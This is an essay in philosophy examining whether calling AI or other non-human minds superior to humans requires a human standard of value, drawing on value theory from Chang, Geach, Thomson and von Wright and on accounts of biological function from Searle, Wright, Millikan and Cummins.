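# Whether Being Better Requires a Human Standard of Value

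## The objection and three meanings of "a human standard"

People rank knives by how well they cut and chess players by how well they play. Philosophers who study value ask whether such rankings report facts about the things ranked or depend on the interests of whoever ranks them. The question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because many writers on the subject describe present or future machines as superior to human beings. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote both as landmark definitions in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

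Some critics answer that claims about superior non-human minds are empty. In their view, nothing is superior to humans except by a standard that humans supply, so such claims reflect only what humans happen to value. If this objection is sound, it applies not just to machines but also to animals, imagined aliens, and any case in which one living thing outdoes another and no person has a stake in the result.

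Pieces of the objection are in print: the technology writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, and Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that "intelligence" is a value-laden word. Assembled into its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. Nothing is better than another thing except in some respect.
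2. Humans pick out the respects.
3. A difference in some respect is superiority only if humans value that respect.
4. So nothing can surpass humans except by a human standard of value.

A respect, or dimension, is a feature by which someone compares two things, such as length, speed or skill at chess. A standard is a respect together with a direction that counts as better. Golfers and bowlers both keep score, but their standards differ because a lower score is better in golf and a higher one is better in bowling.

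Premise 1 is the least controversial. Anyone told that a bicycle is better than a boat will ask "at what?" or "for what?", and the philosopher Ruth Chang calls the consideration that answers this question the "covering value". Premise 2 is plausible because human lists of abilities tend to be parochial. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes, who presumably have general intelligence, are not the standard for it. They point out that humans learn languages easily, reason poorly about abstract propositions, and cannot detect electrical fields in water. A test that humans design will probably emphasize language and leave out the ability to detect electrical fields.

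The argument depends mainly on premise 3. Any two things differ in countless ways, and most of these differences don't make either one better. The Nile is longer than the Thames, for example, but that doesn't make it a better river. Something must determine which side of a difference counts as better, and the critic proposes that only human valuing can do this.

The argument is hard to answer because the critic can accept every measurement. A defender who lists feats, such as faster arithmetic or stronger chess, doesn't refute it, since the critic will reply that humans prize arithmetic and chess. The defender has to find a false premise or a faulty step.

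Premises 1 and 3 entail the conclusion without premise 2. Premise 2 only makes the argument more persuasive, because a reader who has agreed that humans choose the measures is more likely to agree that humans must value whatever they measure. But choosing a measure is different from valuing what it measures, and the phrase "human standard" covers both, along with a third meaning.

### Chosen, valued, or taken as the mark

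A human-chosen measure is a property that humans picked out and named for comparing things, whether or not they care about it. For example, astronomers chose to compare planets by mass, though nobody wants planets to be heavier. Jupiter had more mass than the Earth for billions of years before astronomers compared them.

A human-valued measure is something that humans want there to be more of, or think it is good to have more of, such as years of healthy life.

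A human yardstick is human performance used as the mark to reach or pass. Using one does not require valuing anything either. Someone who says a wall is twice as high as a man can jump is using a human yardstick, but may not want high walls.

All three meanings appear within two pages of *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. The report starts from the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The measure is human-chosen, because humans wrote the formula, but it is not really human-valued, because so many tasks must include some that interest no one. Genewein and colleagues then say that a reader who finds the set of tasks too broad could restrict it to those of "current and future human interest",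 which would make the measure human-valued.

Their working definitions measure AI against people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly at the level of the median individual human, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far above it. They note that this standard changes over time, because people with better tools and textbooks can do more. To keep it constant, they ask the reader to imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform that group, and in less time. This test does not depend on whether anyone cares about the problem.

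Chess shows how easily the meanings can be confused. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is good only by comparison with other humans. "Objectively", they write, he is not good at chess, because an ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better. That seems a little too quick, because they have replaced a human yardstick with a computer one, and calling a player "good at chess" requires some yardstick. But we can establish that a program is better than Carlsen with just the rules and enough games between them. The objection is about this kind of comparative claim, which therefore doesn't need a human yardstick.

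If "human" in the argument's conclusion means "human-chosen", the conclusion is that nothing surpasses humans except in respects that humans have picked out. Perhaps that is true, at least for every claim that a human will ever make, but the same holds of Jupiter's mass, and nobody infers that Jupiter's mass is a matter of human values. If it means "human yardstick", the conclusion is that nothing surpasses humans except by comparison with humans, which is true by definition. Only the "human-valued" reading threatens anyone's position, and it rests on premise 3, with no support from premise 2. A critic who infers the human origin of all superiority from the human origin of our measures is therefore claiming more than the evidence supports.

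When people compare things in a single respect, their choice of respect determines what they look at but doesn't affect the result. With a composite score, the human choice of how to weight the parts helps determine the result, which gives premise 2 some force. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a Model X that combines a system's results on many kinds of task and produces an intelligence score of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that weights the tasks differently and produces a very different score.

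### Describing and evaluating

Premise 3 also depends on a distinction between descriptive claims, which are about how things are, and evaluative claims, which are about whether they are good or bad. "The program won ninety games out of a hundred" is descriptive, while "It is a fine thing that programs win" is evaluative. "The program is better at chess" is hard to classify as either. "Better" sounds like praise, but someone who thinks chess is a waste of life can sincerely say that the program is better at it, and the record of games appears to settle whether that is true.

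The critic's explanation is that chess players care about winning, the rest of us have picked up their way of talking, and the man who despises chess is using a standard he does not share. The defender's explanation is that "better at" describes a relation between a performance and an aim, without praising the aim. Both explanations fit the way people speak about chess, because some people do care about it. An activity that nobody cares about would be a better test.

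The descriptive claim that people value something, which a survey could establish, differs from the evaluative claim that it is valuable. Premise 3 as it stands concerns what humans in fact value, so the critic has to say which humans, and how many. If a single enthusiast is enough, the premise excludes very little, since somebody somewhere cares about almost anything. If it takes most of humanity, then the best player of an obscure card game is not better at it than a beginner, which is hard to believe. The critic's most defensible answer is probably the permissive one, that some person, at some time, has to care.

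### Four different complaints

A critic may hold that a claim of superiority is meaningless, that it is false, that nobody can check it, or that it does not matter. These are separate charges, and answering one may not answer the others, but people often make them together. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that LeCun, an AI researcher, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, that the concept "makes absolutely no sense", and that human generality is an illusion. If the concept makes no sense, the sentence "humans have general intelligence" is meaningless, whereas if human generality is an illusion, the sentence is meaningful but false. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", which treats the dispute as one about fact. LeCun also wrote the argument about Carlsen with three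 co-authors, and that argument works only if a program really is better than a person at something, so his objection is to generality and not to superiority in a single respect.

The charge of meaninglessness has most force against claims that name no respect. A listener can't assess "Machines will be superior to us" until the speaker adds a respect and a direction. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from the online companion to If Anyone Builds It, a book that warns of human extinction through superintelligent AI, gives a different reply. It treats "intelligence" as a label for an observed phenomenon that nobody yet understands well. It points out that over thirty years humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees none, and that a person caught in a forest fire burns whether or not he knows the chemistry of combustion. This is a good answer to anyone who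 demands a precise definition before the conversation can start. It is a weaker answer to premise 3, because a critic can agree that humans and chimpanzees differ enormously and still ask why chemistry prizes should count, given that humans invented them and award them. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, also in the companion, agrees with critics that it is not.

Anyone who calls a claim false accepts that it has a meaning. In Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton described the calculator as "much 'smarter'" than humans at arithmetic and much less capable at higher mathematics. The claim that calculators have surpassed people at mathematics as a whole would therefore be false, but its meaning would be clear.

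A different complaint is that nobody can check whether a machine meets the standard. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), many people expect machines to overtake humans, but no one can clearly explain how wide the gap is now. The standard that Genewein and colleagues set is open to the same complaint, since nobody is going to confine tens of thousands of experts to the technology of 2010 for a decade. Yet we understand well enough what it would mean for a machine to beat them. Goldfeder and colleagues treat a standard that can't be checked as meaningless when they write that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition. That step needs a separate argument, because a claim can be meaningful even if nobody can check it. For example, there was an exact number of Neanderthals alive on a given morning fifty thousand years ago, though no one will ever find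 out what it was.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, mainly argues that machines' superior performance is unimportant. She accepts that machines can be faster or more accurate than people, but asks how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman just by solving problems faster. She also argues that "superhuman" means human but more so, which is why nobody speaks of superhuman cheetahs. A defender can give up the word and still claim that machines surpass us, since cheetahs outrun us whatever we call them. That doesn't answer her view that the machine's lead lies outside what people most value in being human. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), argue more practically that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are "slippery concepts" that cloud our reasoning about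 the future, and that we would do better to talk about capability and power.

Ordinarily, a claim of superiority can be true even if the lead is trivial. But if premise 3 is right, a difference in some respect is superiority only when humans value that respect, so it is false to call a lead superiority when no human cares about it. A critic who holds premise 3 therefore turns a complaint about importance into a complaint about truth. The main dispute is whether that is legitimate.

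### A flask that nobody opens

Suppose a sealed flask of nutrient broth contains equal numbers of two strains of one species of bacteria. The strains differ in a single gene, which lets one strain take up sugar slightly faster when sugar is scarce. As the sugar runs low, that strain keeps dividing while the other starves. Eventually every living cell descends from the faster strain. Nobody watches, opens the flask, or ever learns what happened.

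What, if anything, is the winning strain better at?

The comparison uses no human yardstick, because it doesn't involve human performance. It also has no obvious human-valued measure, because nobody wanted either strain to win. Humans chose the terms we use to describe the flask, such as cell counts and rates of uptake, but how fast the cells divided did not depend on those terms. A defender will say that the winner was better at getting scarce sugar, or at competing in that flask, before anyone thought about it.

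The critic has two replies. The first is that the flask only seems unobserved, because the reader has been watching it in imagination and has called one strain "the winner", which brings in a human fondness for winning. The second, deeper reply compares the bacteria to salt. If a grain of salt and a grain of some more soluble substance are put in a trickle of water, after a while only the salt is left. Few people would say that the salt was better at anything, since it only lasted longer. If the bacteria are a more complicated case of the same thing, then there is more of one strain than the other, and the word "better" adds nothing. Otherwise, something about living things, or about rivalry, must give the difference between the strains a direction that the salt's difference lacks.

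The usual account of superintelligence has the same gap. *AI as IA* (2025) describes it as explaining "super" intelligence as "more of the same", meaning more general human intelligence. But "more" is a quantity, so the account still needs a standard that makes more count as better. One candidate is human practice, as in chess, where the rules fix what counts as winning and people keep the game going. Another is biological function, if a heart that pumps blood well does what hearts are for, whatever anyone thinks of hearts. A third is success against rivals, which would give a direction even to events in the flask. An agent's own goals might also supply a direction wherever an agent is trying to do something, whether or not any human shares those goals or would recognise them.

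## Better than, better at and better for

Much of philosophers' work on the words "good" and "better" supports premise 1, that things are better only in some respect. That work gives less support to premise 3, that superiority depends on what humans value.

### Better in what respect?

Chang's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1997 volume on whether values can be compared, argues that "better than" relates three things, although it seems to relate only two, as "taller than" does. In her formula, x is better than y with respect to V, where V is the covering value. Speakers often leave V unsaid because the context makes it obvious, but a listener who has no idea what V is can't fully understand the claim. Her example is the statement, with no V given, that philosophy is better than pushpin, a children's game. Philosophy may give people more understanding, but pushpin may be more relaxing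 and better training for hand and eye.

Chang compares "better" with "greater", a word that need not involve value. One rod can be greater than another in length, mass or conductivity, but it can't simply be greater. Someone might object that one value, such as happiness, has a special status, so that "better" with nothing added means "better with respect to happiness". Chang replies that the comparison would still be relative to a value, and that the speaker would only have settled which one.

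The same argument doesn't give a critic premise 3. Even if every comparison needs a value, it doesn't follow that somebody has to value whatever fills the third place, because Chang uses "value" for any consideration that allows a meaningful evaluative comparison. Her examples include cruelty, dishonour and tawdriness, along with how much something pleases her grandmother. One hotel lobby can be tawdrier than another although nobody wants tawdry lobbies, so a respect can support a comparison without anyone wanting more of it. The critic can still reply that people do mind tawdriness and cruelty, even if they want less of them, and that Chang's list includes nothing to which everyone is indifferent.

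Her example of a piano competition separates the standard from the tastes of the person applying it. Anastice and Beatrice are competing for a prize for musical talent. If the judge chooses Anastice because she played his favourite Chopin, or because she looked elegant, Beatrice has a fair complaint. Praising Anastice's delightful phrasing doesn't answer that complaint, since Beatrice's may have been more delightful. The organisers presumably prize musical talent, so this standard does have human valuing behind it, but a judge who is bored by the piano could still apply it correctly.

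The respect in which two things are compared also has to apply to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of the number four and the colour blue, which nobody can compare for tastiness. A claim that one thing is better than another can therefore fail even when the speaker names a respect and cares deeply about it.

### Red cars and good cars

In 1956 the philosopher Peter Geach reached a similar conclusion about "good" itself. His paper *Good and Evil* distinguishes two kinds of adjective. "Red" is predicative, which means that "this is a red car" splits into "this is red" and "this is a car". If one person sees that a distant object is red, and another, who is colour-blind but has sharper eyes, sees that it is a car, together they can conclude that it is a red car. "Big" is attributive and doesn't split this way. If it did, a big flea would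 be a big animal, since a flea is an animal. Geach argues that "good" is also attributive. Nobody could find out that something is a good car by learning from one friend that it is good and from another that it is a car.

Geach concludes that something can be good or bad only as a particular kind of thing, and that the noun naming the kind must have enough content to set a standard. "Thing" and "event" have too little content. He says it is senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good event, but that it was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god.

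Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Normativity* (2008), agrees with Geach that "good" needs something to complete it, but points out that this is not always a noun. People are good at crossword puzzles, good with children, or good as Ophelia in *Hamlet*, and there isn't a kind of thing to match each of these. She therefore speaks of being good in a respect. Suppose the selectors of a tennis team say of Alfred, "He's good", and the selectors of a chess team say, "He's bad." Both can be right, but if they were simply reporting the properties of goodness and badness, Alfred would have both at once.

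Thomson also asks what sets the standard when a noun does complete the adjective. She answers that some kinds are goodness-fixing, meaning that what it is to be a thing of that kind settles what a good one must be like. Toasters are such a kind, because anyone who knows what a toaster is knows roughly what a good one does. Pebbles don't seem to be, because a person can know everything about what makes something a pebble without knowing what a good pebble would be. A standard comes in only when someone wants a pebble for some purpose, such as skimming it across a pond.

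A thing's kind is the first plausible basis for calling it better that makes no reference to anyone's approval. If the standard for toasters follows from what toasters are, a person who hates toast can apply it correctly. The critic can reply that toasters, tennis players and hygrometers exist only because of what people wanted, so perhaps humans put the standard into each kind when they created it. Living things are the natural place to look for a kind that sets its own standard, if the function of a heart or an eye can supply one as a designer does for a toaster.

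### Being good at something and being good for someone

The Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright distinguished several uses of "good" in *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963). In the chapter *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, he calls a thing instrumentally good when it serves some purpose well, as a good knife does. People have technical goodness when they are good at a skill. Another chapter, *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, covers what is good for a thing or a being, as medicine is good for the sick and rain is good for crops.

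Plato had already noticed that skill can serve opposite ends. In Book I of the *Republic*, Socrates gets Polemarchus to admit that whoever is best at guarding something is also best at stealing it. He then teases him that if justice is a skill at keeping money safe, a just man must be a kind of thief. In the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates argues that the expert in arithmetic is the most dependable liar about sums, since an ignorant person who tries to give a wrong answer may give the right one by accident. A guard who becomes a thief keeps all his skill, but that skill is now bad for the owner it used to benefit.

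English has separate words for some of these failings. Von Wright observes, crediting Norman Malcolm, that a watchdog too deaf to hear strangers is a poor watchdog, whereas one that bites the family is a bad one. We might likewise call a hammer bad rather than poor if it drives nails efficiently but damages the wood. We call a thing "poor" when it doesn't serve its purpose well, and "bad" when it has some other feature people dislike. If ranking things by how well they serve a purpose were the same as ranking them by how much people like them, this distinction would be useless.

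What is good for one person can be bad for another. In *Goodness and Advice*, Thomson (1999) imagines a football final in which her team beats yours. She says, "That's good," and you say, "That's bad." She doubts there is any way to decide which of you is right if the question is whether the result is simply good, as opposed to good for someone. There is no such difficulty in deciding which team played better football.

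David Wiggins (2009) resists separating these senses so cleanly. He develops von Wright's suggestion that the central case of something good is a being's faring well, and tries to explain other kinds of goodness, including technical goodness, by their connection with it. If he is right, people may count skill as a form of goodness only because skills generally help someone to live well. But this need not affect how individuals are ranked, because a skilled pickpocket who ruins his life by his trade is still better at it than a clumsy one. The central case also need not be a human life, since other beings fare well or badly too.

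### Is anything simply good?

Some philosophers hold that some things are good simpliciter, that is, good without being good at something, for someone or as a kind of thing. G. E. Moore took this view in *Principia Ethica* (1903), arguing that "good" names a property that all good things share. He also thought this property was nonnatural, so ordinary observation and experiment would not reveal it. Thomson objects that this makes goodness mysterious for no reason. We can find out fairly easily whether something is a good ham sandwich, but it is unclear how anyone would find out whether it was simply a good thing.

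Moore's defenders answer that facts about English can't settle the matter, because "good" may have another use even if it usually works like "big", and if it doesn't, philosophers can introduce a new word for the property they mean. They also point out that someone can call a nuclear missile a bad thing without thinking it is a poor missile. Geach could reply that the speaker means it is bad for the people it might kill, but some people who condemn such weapons would deny that this is all they mean.

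Rach Cosker-Rowland's *In defence of good simpliciter* examines the arguments of Geach, Thomson and their allies. Some of these sceptics deny that there is a concept of good simpliciter, and others deny that there is such a property. Cosker-Rowland claims that there is an initial case against both denials and that every argument for them fails.

Richard Kraut rejects absolute goodness, his name for good simpliciter, for a more practical reason. He argues that it gives nobody a reason to do anything, and that ethics should instead ask what is good for people. In *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011), he calls absolute goodness an "illusory and insidious" category of practical thought. He bases the charge that it is insidious on cases like euthanasia. He thinks doctors and judges who oppose euthanasia try to protect life as a good thing without asking whom it is good for. He also thinks a doctor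 who acted for the sake of absolute goodness would be chilly towards patients.

Arpaly (2013), in a review with the same title as the book, doubts these examples. She says we expect doctors and parents to be devoted to particular people, so examples about them make any wider motive look cold. A mathematician who proves theorems because she thinks the activity good in itself doesn't seem cold, as long as we think of her as a mathematician rather than as a mother. Orsi (2013), in *How to Be a Friend of Absolute Goodness*, likewise argues that a person whose motives centre on absolute value need not treat others impersonally. The dispute remains open, and Abma, in the survey *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, finds that much of it consists of attacks on one concept or the other.

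Neither Moore's view nor Kraut's helps the critic of superior non-human minds much. If Moore was right, something can be better without anyone supplying a standard, which makes both premise 1 and premise 3 doubtful. If Kraut is right, premise 1 survives, but nothing follows about human valuing. Arpaly stresses that Kraut does not think it is "all subjective". What is good for a creature may depend on the creature and not on what people think of it. To reach premise 3, the critic needs an argument that a standard gets its force from human approval.

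### Does "good" commend?

R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952) is the best-known source of such an argument. Hare held that the main function of "good" is to commend. A person who calls a book good is recommending it. Facts about its plot or style are the criteria for the recommendation, not the meaning of the word. If Hare is right, "better" always expresses somebody's approval, and premise 3 looks almost right.

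Good knives are sharp, good stomachs digest and good hygrometers measure humidity accurately. These properties have nothing in common, and Geach's account might seem to leave it mysterious why we use one word for all of them. Hare's explanation is that we use "good" to commend in every case.

Geach, who attributes the view to a group he calls the "Oxford Moralists", replies with an analogy from arithmetic. The square of 2 is double 2, and the square of 3 is three times 3. We can't multiply every number by the same number to get its square, but "the square of" is neither ambiguous nor an expression of approval. Once someone names the number, its square is fixed. In the same way, he argues, what it takes to be a good knife or a good stomach is fixed once we know what knives and stomachs are, regardless of anyone's tastes.

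Geach points out that calling a man a good burglar or a good cut-throat is not commending him. The description might guide a commando leader recruiting for a special job, but such occasions are too rare to explain what the words mean. Similarly, a toxicologist who finds that one compound kills at a tenth of the dose of another can report that it is the more effective poison and still wish that neither existed.

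Hare's side answers that "good" can appear in invisible quotation marks. When a newspaper reports that Hutton batted on a good wicket, the reporter means that it was the sort of wicket cricket fans call good, and isn't praising the pitch. "Good burglar" would likewise mean the sort of burglar whom burglars admire. Geach replies that someone who understood how cricket worked but cared nothing for it could say what a good batting wicket was without consulting the fans.

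We can test the two explanations by changing the fans' tastes and leaving the game alone. Suppose spectators tire of long innings and come to love pitches on which batsmen are out within minutes. If "good batting wicket" described what the fans admire, these pitches would now be good batting wickets. But they would still be terrible for batting, which favours Geach's explanation.

Hare was right that goodness and choice are connected. Geach himself says it would be nonsense to describe a people who, whenever they wanted things of some kind, chose the ones they thought bad. Von Wright similarly says that recommending a knife as good assumes that the hearer has something to cut. In both accounts the connection is conditional. Someone who wants a poison has a reason to choose the effective one, and this is true even if nobody wants one. Calling someone a good chess player is even further from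 commending. It may praise her, but it doesn't recommend using her for anything, because for von Wright a good chess player is not good for any purpose beyond the game.

Cosker-Rowland's own theory gives Hare's approach more modern support. According to *Reasons as the Unity among the Varieties of Goodness* (2016), good simpliciter, good for and good as a kind of thing all consist in reasons for certain sets of agents to have favourable attitudes. Even this theory does not establish premise 3, which is about what humans in fact value. Someone can have a reason to admire a thing that he ignores, and it is not obvious that an agent with reasons has to be human.

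So neither the person who says "better" nor most of humanity needs to approve. The critic can still use the permissive version of premise 3, which requires only that somebody cares at some time. Burglary and poison meet that requirement because burglars and poisoners care about them.

### Sorting gravel

We can test the permissive version with an activity that nobody has ever valued. Quarries sort gravel by size because builders want it that way, but suppose nobody has ever wanted a row of stones ordered from lightest to heaviest.

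We can measure how close a row of stones comes to that order by counting the pairs in which the heavier stone comes first. A row of n stones contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so for five stones the count ranges from zero, when the row is in order, to ten, when it is reversed.

Two streams might each drop five stones along their beds, the first leaving one pair in the wrong order and the second leaving four. The first row is closer to the order we described, and would be even if nobody had counted. But we could also say that the second stream is better at mixing stones. If we had asked for the heaviest stone first, the first stream would have nine pairs wrong and the second only six. Nothing about the streams makes one of these descriptions the right one. The critic is correct here that the rows differ, but whoever describes them decides which one counts as better.

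Two prisoners could take the place of the streams. The commandant of their labour camp orders them to lay out stones from lightest to heaviest because he wants them to do pointless work. Every evening the guards kick the rows apart. Nobody at the camp wants ordered stones, and the prisoners hate the job. One prisoner usually gets one pair wrong, and the other usually gets four wrong.

The first prisoner is better at the task. It would be very odd to deny this just because nobody values the task, or to claim that it becomes true only once someone does. The prisoners, unlike the streams, have a condition of success. The lightest stone must come first, and every pair out of order is a mistake, so fewer errors means a better performance.

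Premise 3 requires that humans value the respect in which the two prisoners differ, which here is accuracy in ordering stones by weight. The critic will look for hidden values and find that the commandant values the prisoners' misery and the prisoners value not being punished, but neither value produces the ranking. The commandant would be just as pleased with two clumsy sorters as with two skilful ones, so his pleasure can't be what makes one prisoner better than the other.

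A condition of success can still be too vague to settle who is better. Suppose one prisoner lays out five hundred stones a day with many errors, while the other lays out a hundred with none. The first does more sorting, but there may be no answer to whether he does it better. Von Wright explains that we have to ask what a person wants to do and how he wants to do it, because "well" needs another adverb to give it content. For a man carving meat who wants even slices, the better knife cuts more smoothly. In the camp, "well" might mean "quickly" or "accurately", and if the commandant hasn't said how to weigh the two, neither prisoner is better overall. Doing more of something is doing it better when the activity has a condition of success under which more of it counts as more success.

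Von Wright thinks that "this knife is better" makes sense only given what a user wants from the knife. He adds that once we know what the user wants, the judgment is true or false. A carver who believes that the sharper knife will cut more smoothly can be wrong. The critic therefore has a point about knives, because someone's wants help determine which knife counts as better. The prisoners' case suggests that skill requires less, only a task that someone has set or taken on, whether or not anyone values it.

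A critic may weaken premise 3 again and say that a difference is superiority only if some human *could* value it. But people could come to value almost anything, including the order of stones. The premise was meant to rule out claims of superiority over humans, and this version would rule out hardly any.

The defender also faces a difficulty. If stating a condition of success is enough, claims of superiority are very easy to make. The dead are better than the living at keeping still, if someone sets that as the task. Thomson makes a similar point about "good" when she says that being good in some respect is a boring property, because everything has it. Something that is good for nothing else is at least good for use in a discussion of whether everything is good in some respect. Whether a lead is worth caring about is therefore a further question, and human values, or someone's values, may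 well matter to the answer.

In the gravel case, a human set the prisoners' task, and without him there would have been no correct order. This is a deeper dependence on humans than in the case of Jupiter's mass, because a comparison of masses needs no direction. The critic can still argue that humans must at least *make* every standard, even if they need not value it. That claim fails if a direction can come from biological functions or from the goals of a non-human agent.

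### Meeting a standard that someone else made

Even if humans make every standard, it doesn't follow that they meet those standards best, or that a non-human that outperforms them only appears to do so. People invented chess, but its rules define checkmate without restricting what sort of creature can deliver it. If a visitor from another planet learned the rules and consistently beat every grandmaster, it would be better at chess than any of us.

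Von Wright holds that regularly beating an opponent at a game like chess is part of being better than that opponent, not just a symptom of greater skill. By contrast, a brilliant record at medical school suggests that someone will be a good doctor, but it can mislead, because a doctor's job isn't to pass examinations. Even if the grandmasters disliked the visitor and wished it had never come, the chess results would be the same.

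The visitor is better at chess than human chess players, even if we don't call the visitor a chess player. Someone might object to calling the visitor one because being a chess player means belonging to a human community with its clubs, rivalries and love of the game. Von Wright notes that not everyone who can sing is a singer, since the title may require training or a profession. If "chess player" is a title of that kind, we can withhold it from the visitor. But von Wright also points out that a knife with a heavy handle can be good *as* a hammer, although it isn't a hammer and so can't be a good hammer. In the same way, the visitor is good as a chess player, with or without the title.

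Some human practices are less straightforward than chess. Von Wright thinks that doctors' skill depends on how well they serve a need, and our idea of a good doctor would be quite different if doctors weren't there to cure the sick. The standard in medicine therefore depends on what humans value, but a non-human could still meet it by curing more patients. The arts are harder, because he doubts that any test settles who is the better composer. That difficulty applies to the claim that a non-human had surpassed Bach, as it already does to the claim that one human composer surpasses another.

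The critic's remaining complaint is that the visitor is superior "only by our standard". The standard did come from us, but the visitor can still be better. If a host invents a card game, teaches it to his guests and then loses to one of them every evening for a month, she is the better player even though he made up the rules.

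## Functions and needs of living things

A critic can trace the standards for toasters and chess back to human purposes, because humans made both, but nobody designed the heart. If a weak heart is a poor one because of what hearts do in animals, then at least one standard does not come from human purposes.

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle denies that any such standards exist. He distinguishes the features that things have independently of anyone's mind from "observer relative" features, which they have only in relation to the people who observe or use them. An object has its mass and chemical composition whatever anyone thinks of it, but it is a screwdriver only because people made it, use it or regard it as one. On his view, observer relative features are not matters of opinion, since someone who takes the screwdriver for a spoon is wrong.

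Searle argues that biological functions, like the functions of screwdrivers, depend on what people value. Hearts pump blood, and circulating blood helps to keep animals alive, whether or not anyone knows it. But in his view, a person who says that pumping is the heart's *function* also assumes that survival is worth having. If we thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and noisier hearts would be better. He says biologists do discover functions, but the only natural facts they discover are causes, and they have already taken the value of survival for granted. This is why we talk about heart disease and about better and worse hearts, but not about better and worse stones, unless someone is using the stones for something.

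Searle thinks that a function needs a mind that values something. This is close to premise 3, that a difference is superiority only if humans value the respect in question, but Searle thinks that some other animals can also give things functions. A chimpanzee that picks up a stone to crack nuts presumably makes it a hammer, and the stone can then be better or worse as a hammer.

### Functions that natural selection explains

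In 1973 Larry Wright defined function without referring to anyone's values. On his definition, "the function of X is Z" means that X is there because it does Z, and that Z is a result of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function. Noses hold up glasses, but that isn't why people have noses, so it isn't a function of noses. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the debate and regards much of the later work as refinement of his idea.

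Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tie Wright's "because" to natural selection. Under the definition in Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions*, a trait has a "proper function", roughly, if it is a copy of earlier traits that did something and it exists partly because they did it. Millum's *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil* (2006) illustrates this with sparrows. Predators caught fewer of the sparrows with mottled brown feathers, so those sparrows left more descendants with the same feathers, and the function of the colouring is camouflage. A thing can also get its function from whatever produced it. A sparrow's nest isn't a copy of an earlier nest, but sparrows build nests because nest-building protected their ancestors' chicks, so the nest's function is to protect chicks.

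A heart can malfunction regardless of what anyone thinks of it, because its function depends on its history. Ancestral animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which inherited similar hearts, so animals now have hearts because earlier hearts pumped. A defect that leaves one animal with a heart that barely pumps doesn't change that history. Pumping is still that heart's function, and the heart fails to perform it. A function also doesn't have to be what usually happens. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, as Millum points out, but fertilising eggs is still their function.

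The account also covers the two strains of bacteria in the sealed flask. Bacteria have machinery for taking up sugar because taking up sugar kept their ancestors alive. When sugar ran short, the faster strain took up more of it, which is what the machinery is for. The grain of salt that outlasted a more soluble grain has no comparable history, because it isn't a copy of earlier grains that lasted.

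William Harvey described pumping blood as the heart's chief function in 1616, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so he can't have meant that natural selection had favoured hearts for pumping. Searle says that his heart would still have the function of pumping if Darwin's theory turned out to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reports two replies. Millikan says that she is defining a theoretical term, not analysing ordinary speech, while Neander says that the concept to analyse is the one biologists use. Searle doesn't object to people introducing technical terms. But if he accepts Millikan's term, he has to accept that hearts can fail to perform their proper functions when nobody is watching. The remaining dispute is whether this is failure in any interesting sense.

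Searle thinks that living things don't have functions independently of us. If we define functions by causes, he argues, there is nothing especially functional about them, and if we define them by values such as survival and health, they depend on us. The defender's best answer is that some causal histories set a condition for success. The prisoners who sorted gravel had such a condition because a commandant gave them the task. A heart has one because it exists only as a result of what earlier hearts did, and it may or may not do the same. Searle can insist that a heart that "fails" just doesn't do what its ancestors did. He may be right, but that is enough to give the difference between a strong heart and a weak one a direction. That direction doesn't change with our values, since animals would still have hearts because hearts pump, even if everyone came to love the thumping.

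### Roles in a system, and doubts about malfunction

Robert Cummins argues in *Functional Analysis* (1975) that we cite a trait's function to explain how a larger system manages to do something. He rejects the idea that we cite it to explain why the trait is there, which is one of the assumptions that he thinks hampered earlier philosophers and were never properly defended. An animal delivers oxygen to its tissues partly because its heart pumps blood, and the heart pumps because of what its chambers and valves do. We can explain in the same way how pistons help a car carry passengers. These explanations don't depend on a trait's history, which suits palaeontologists, who usually can't find out how selection acted on an extinct animal.

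Cummins's account helps the defender much less. It applies just as well to outcomes that are bad for the organism, so we can analyse what each part of a body contributes to a disease or to death. On this account, nothing can malfunction, and Cummins accepts this. If a heart has a hole in its septum, the wall between its two sides, and can't circulate enough blood to keep the animal alive, it lacks that function. Whoever does the analysis chooses which capacity to explain, much as astronomers chose to compare planets by mass. The results are objective, but they don't make one heart better than another.

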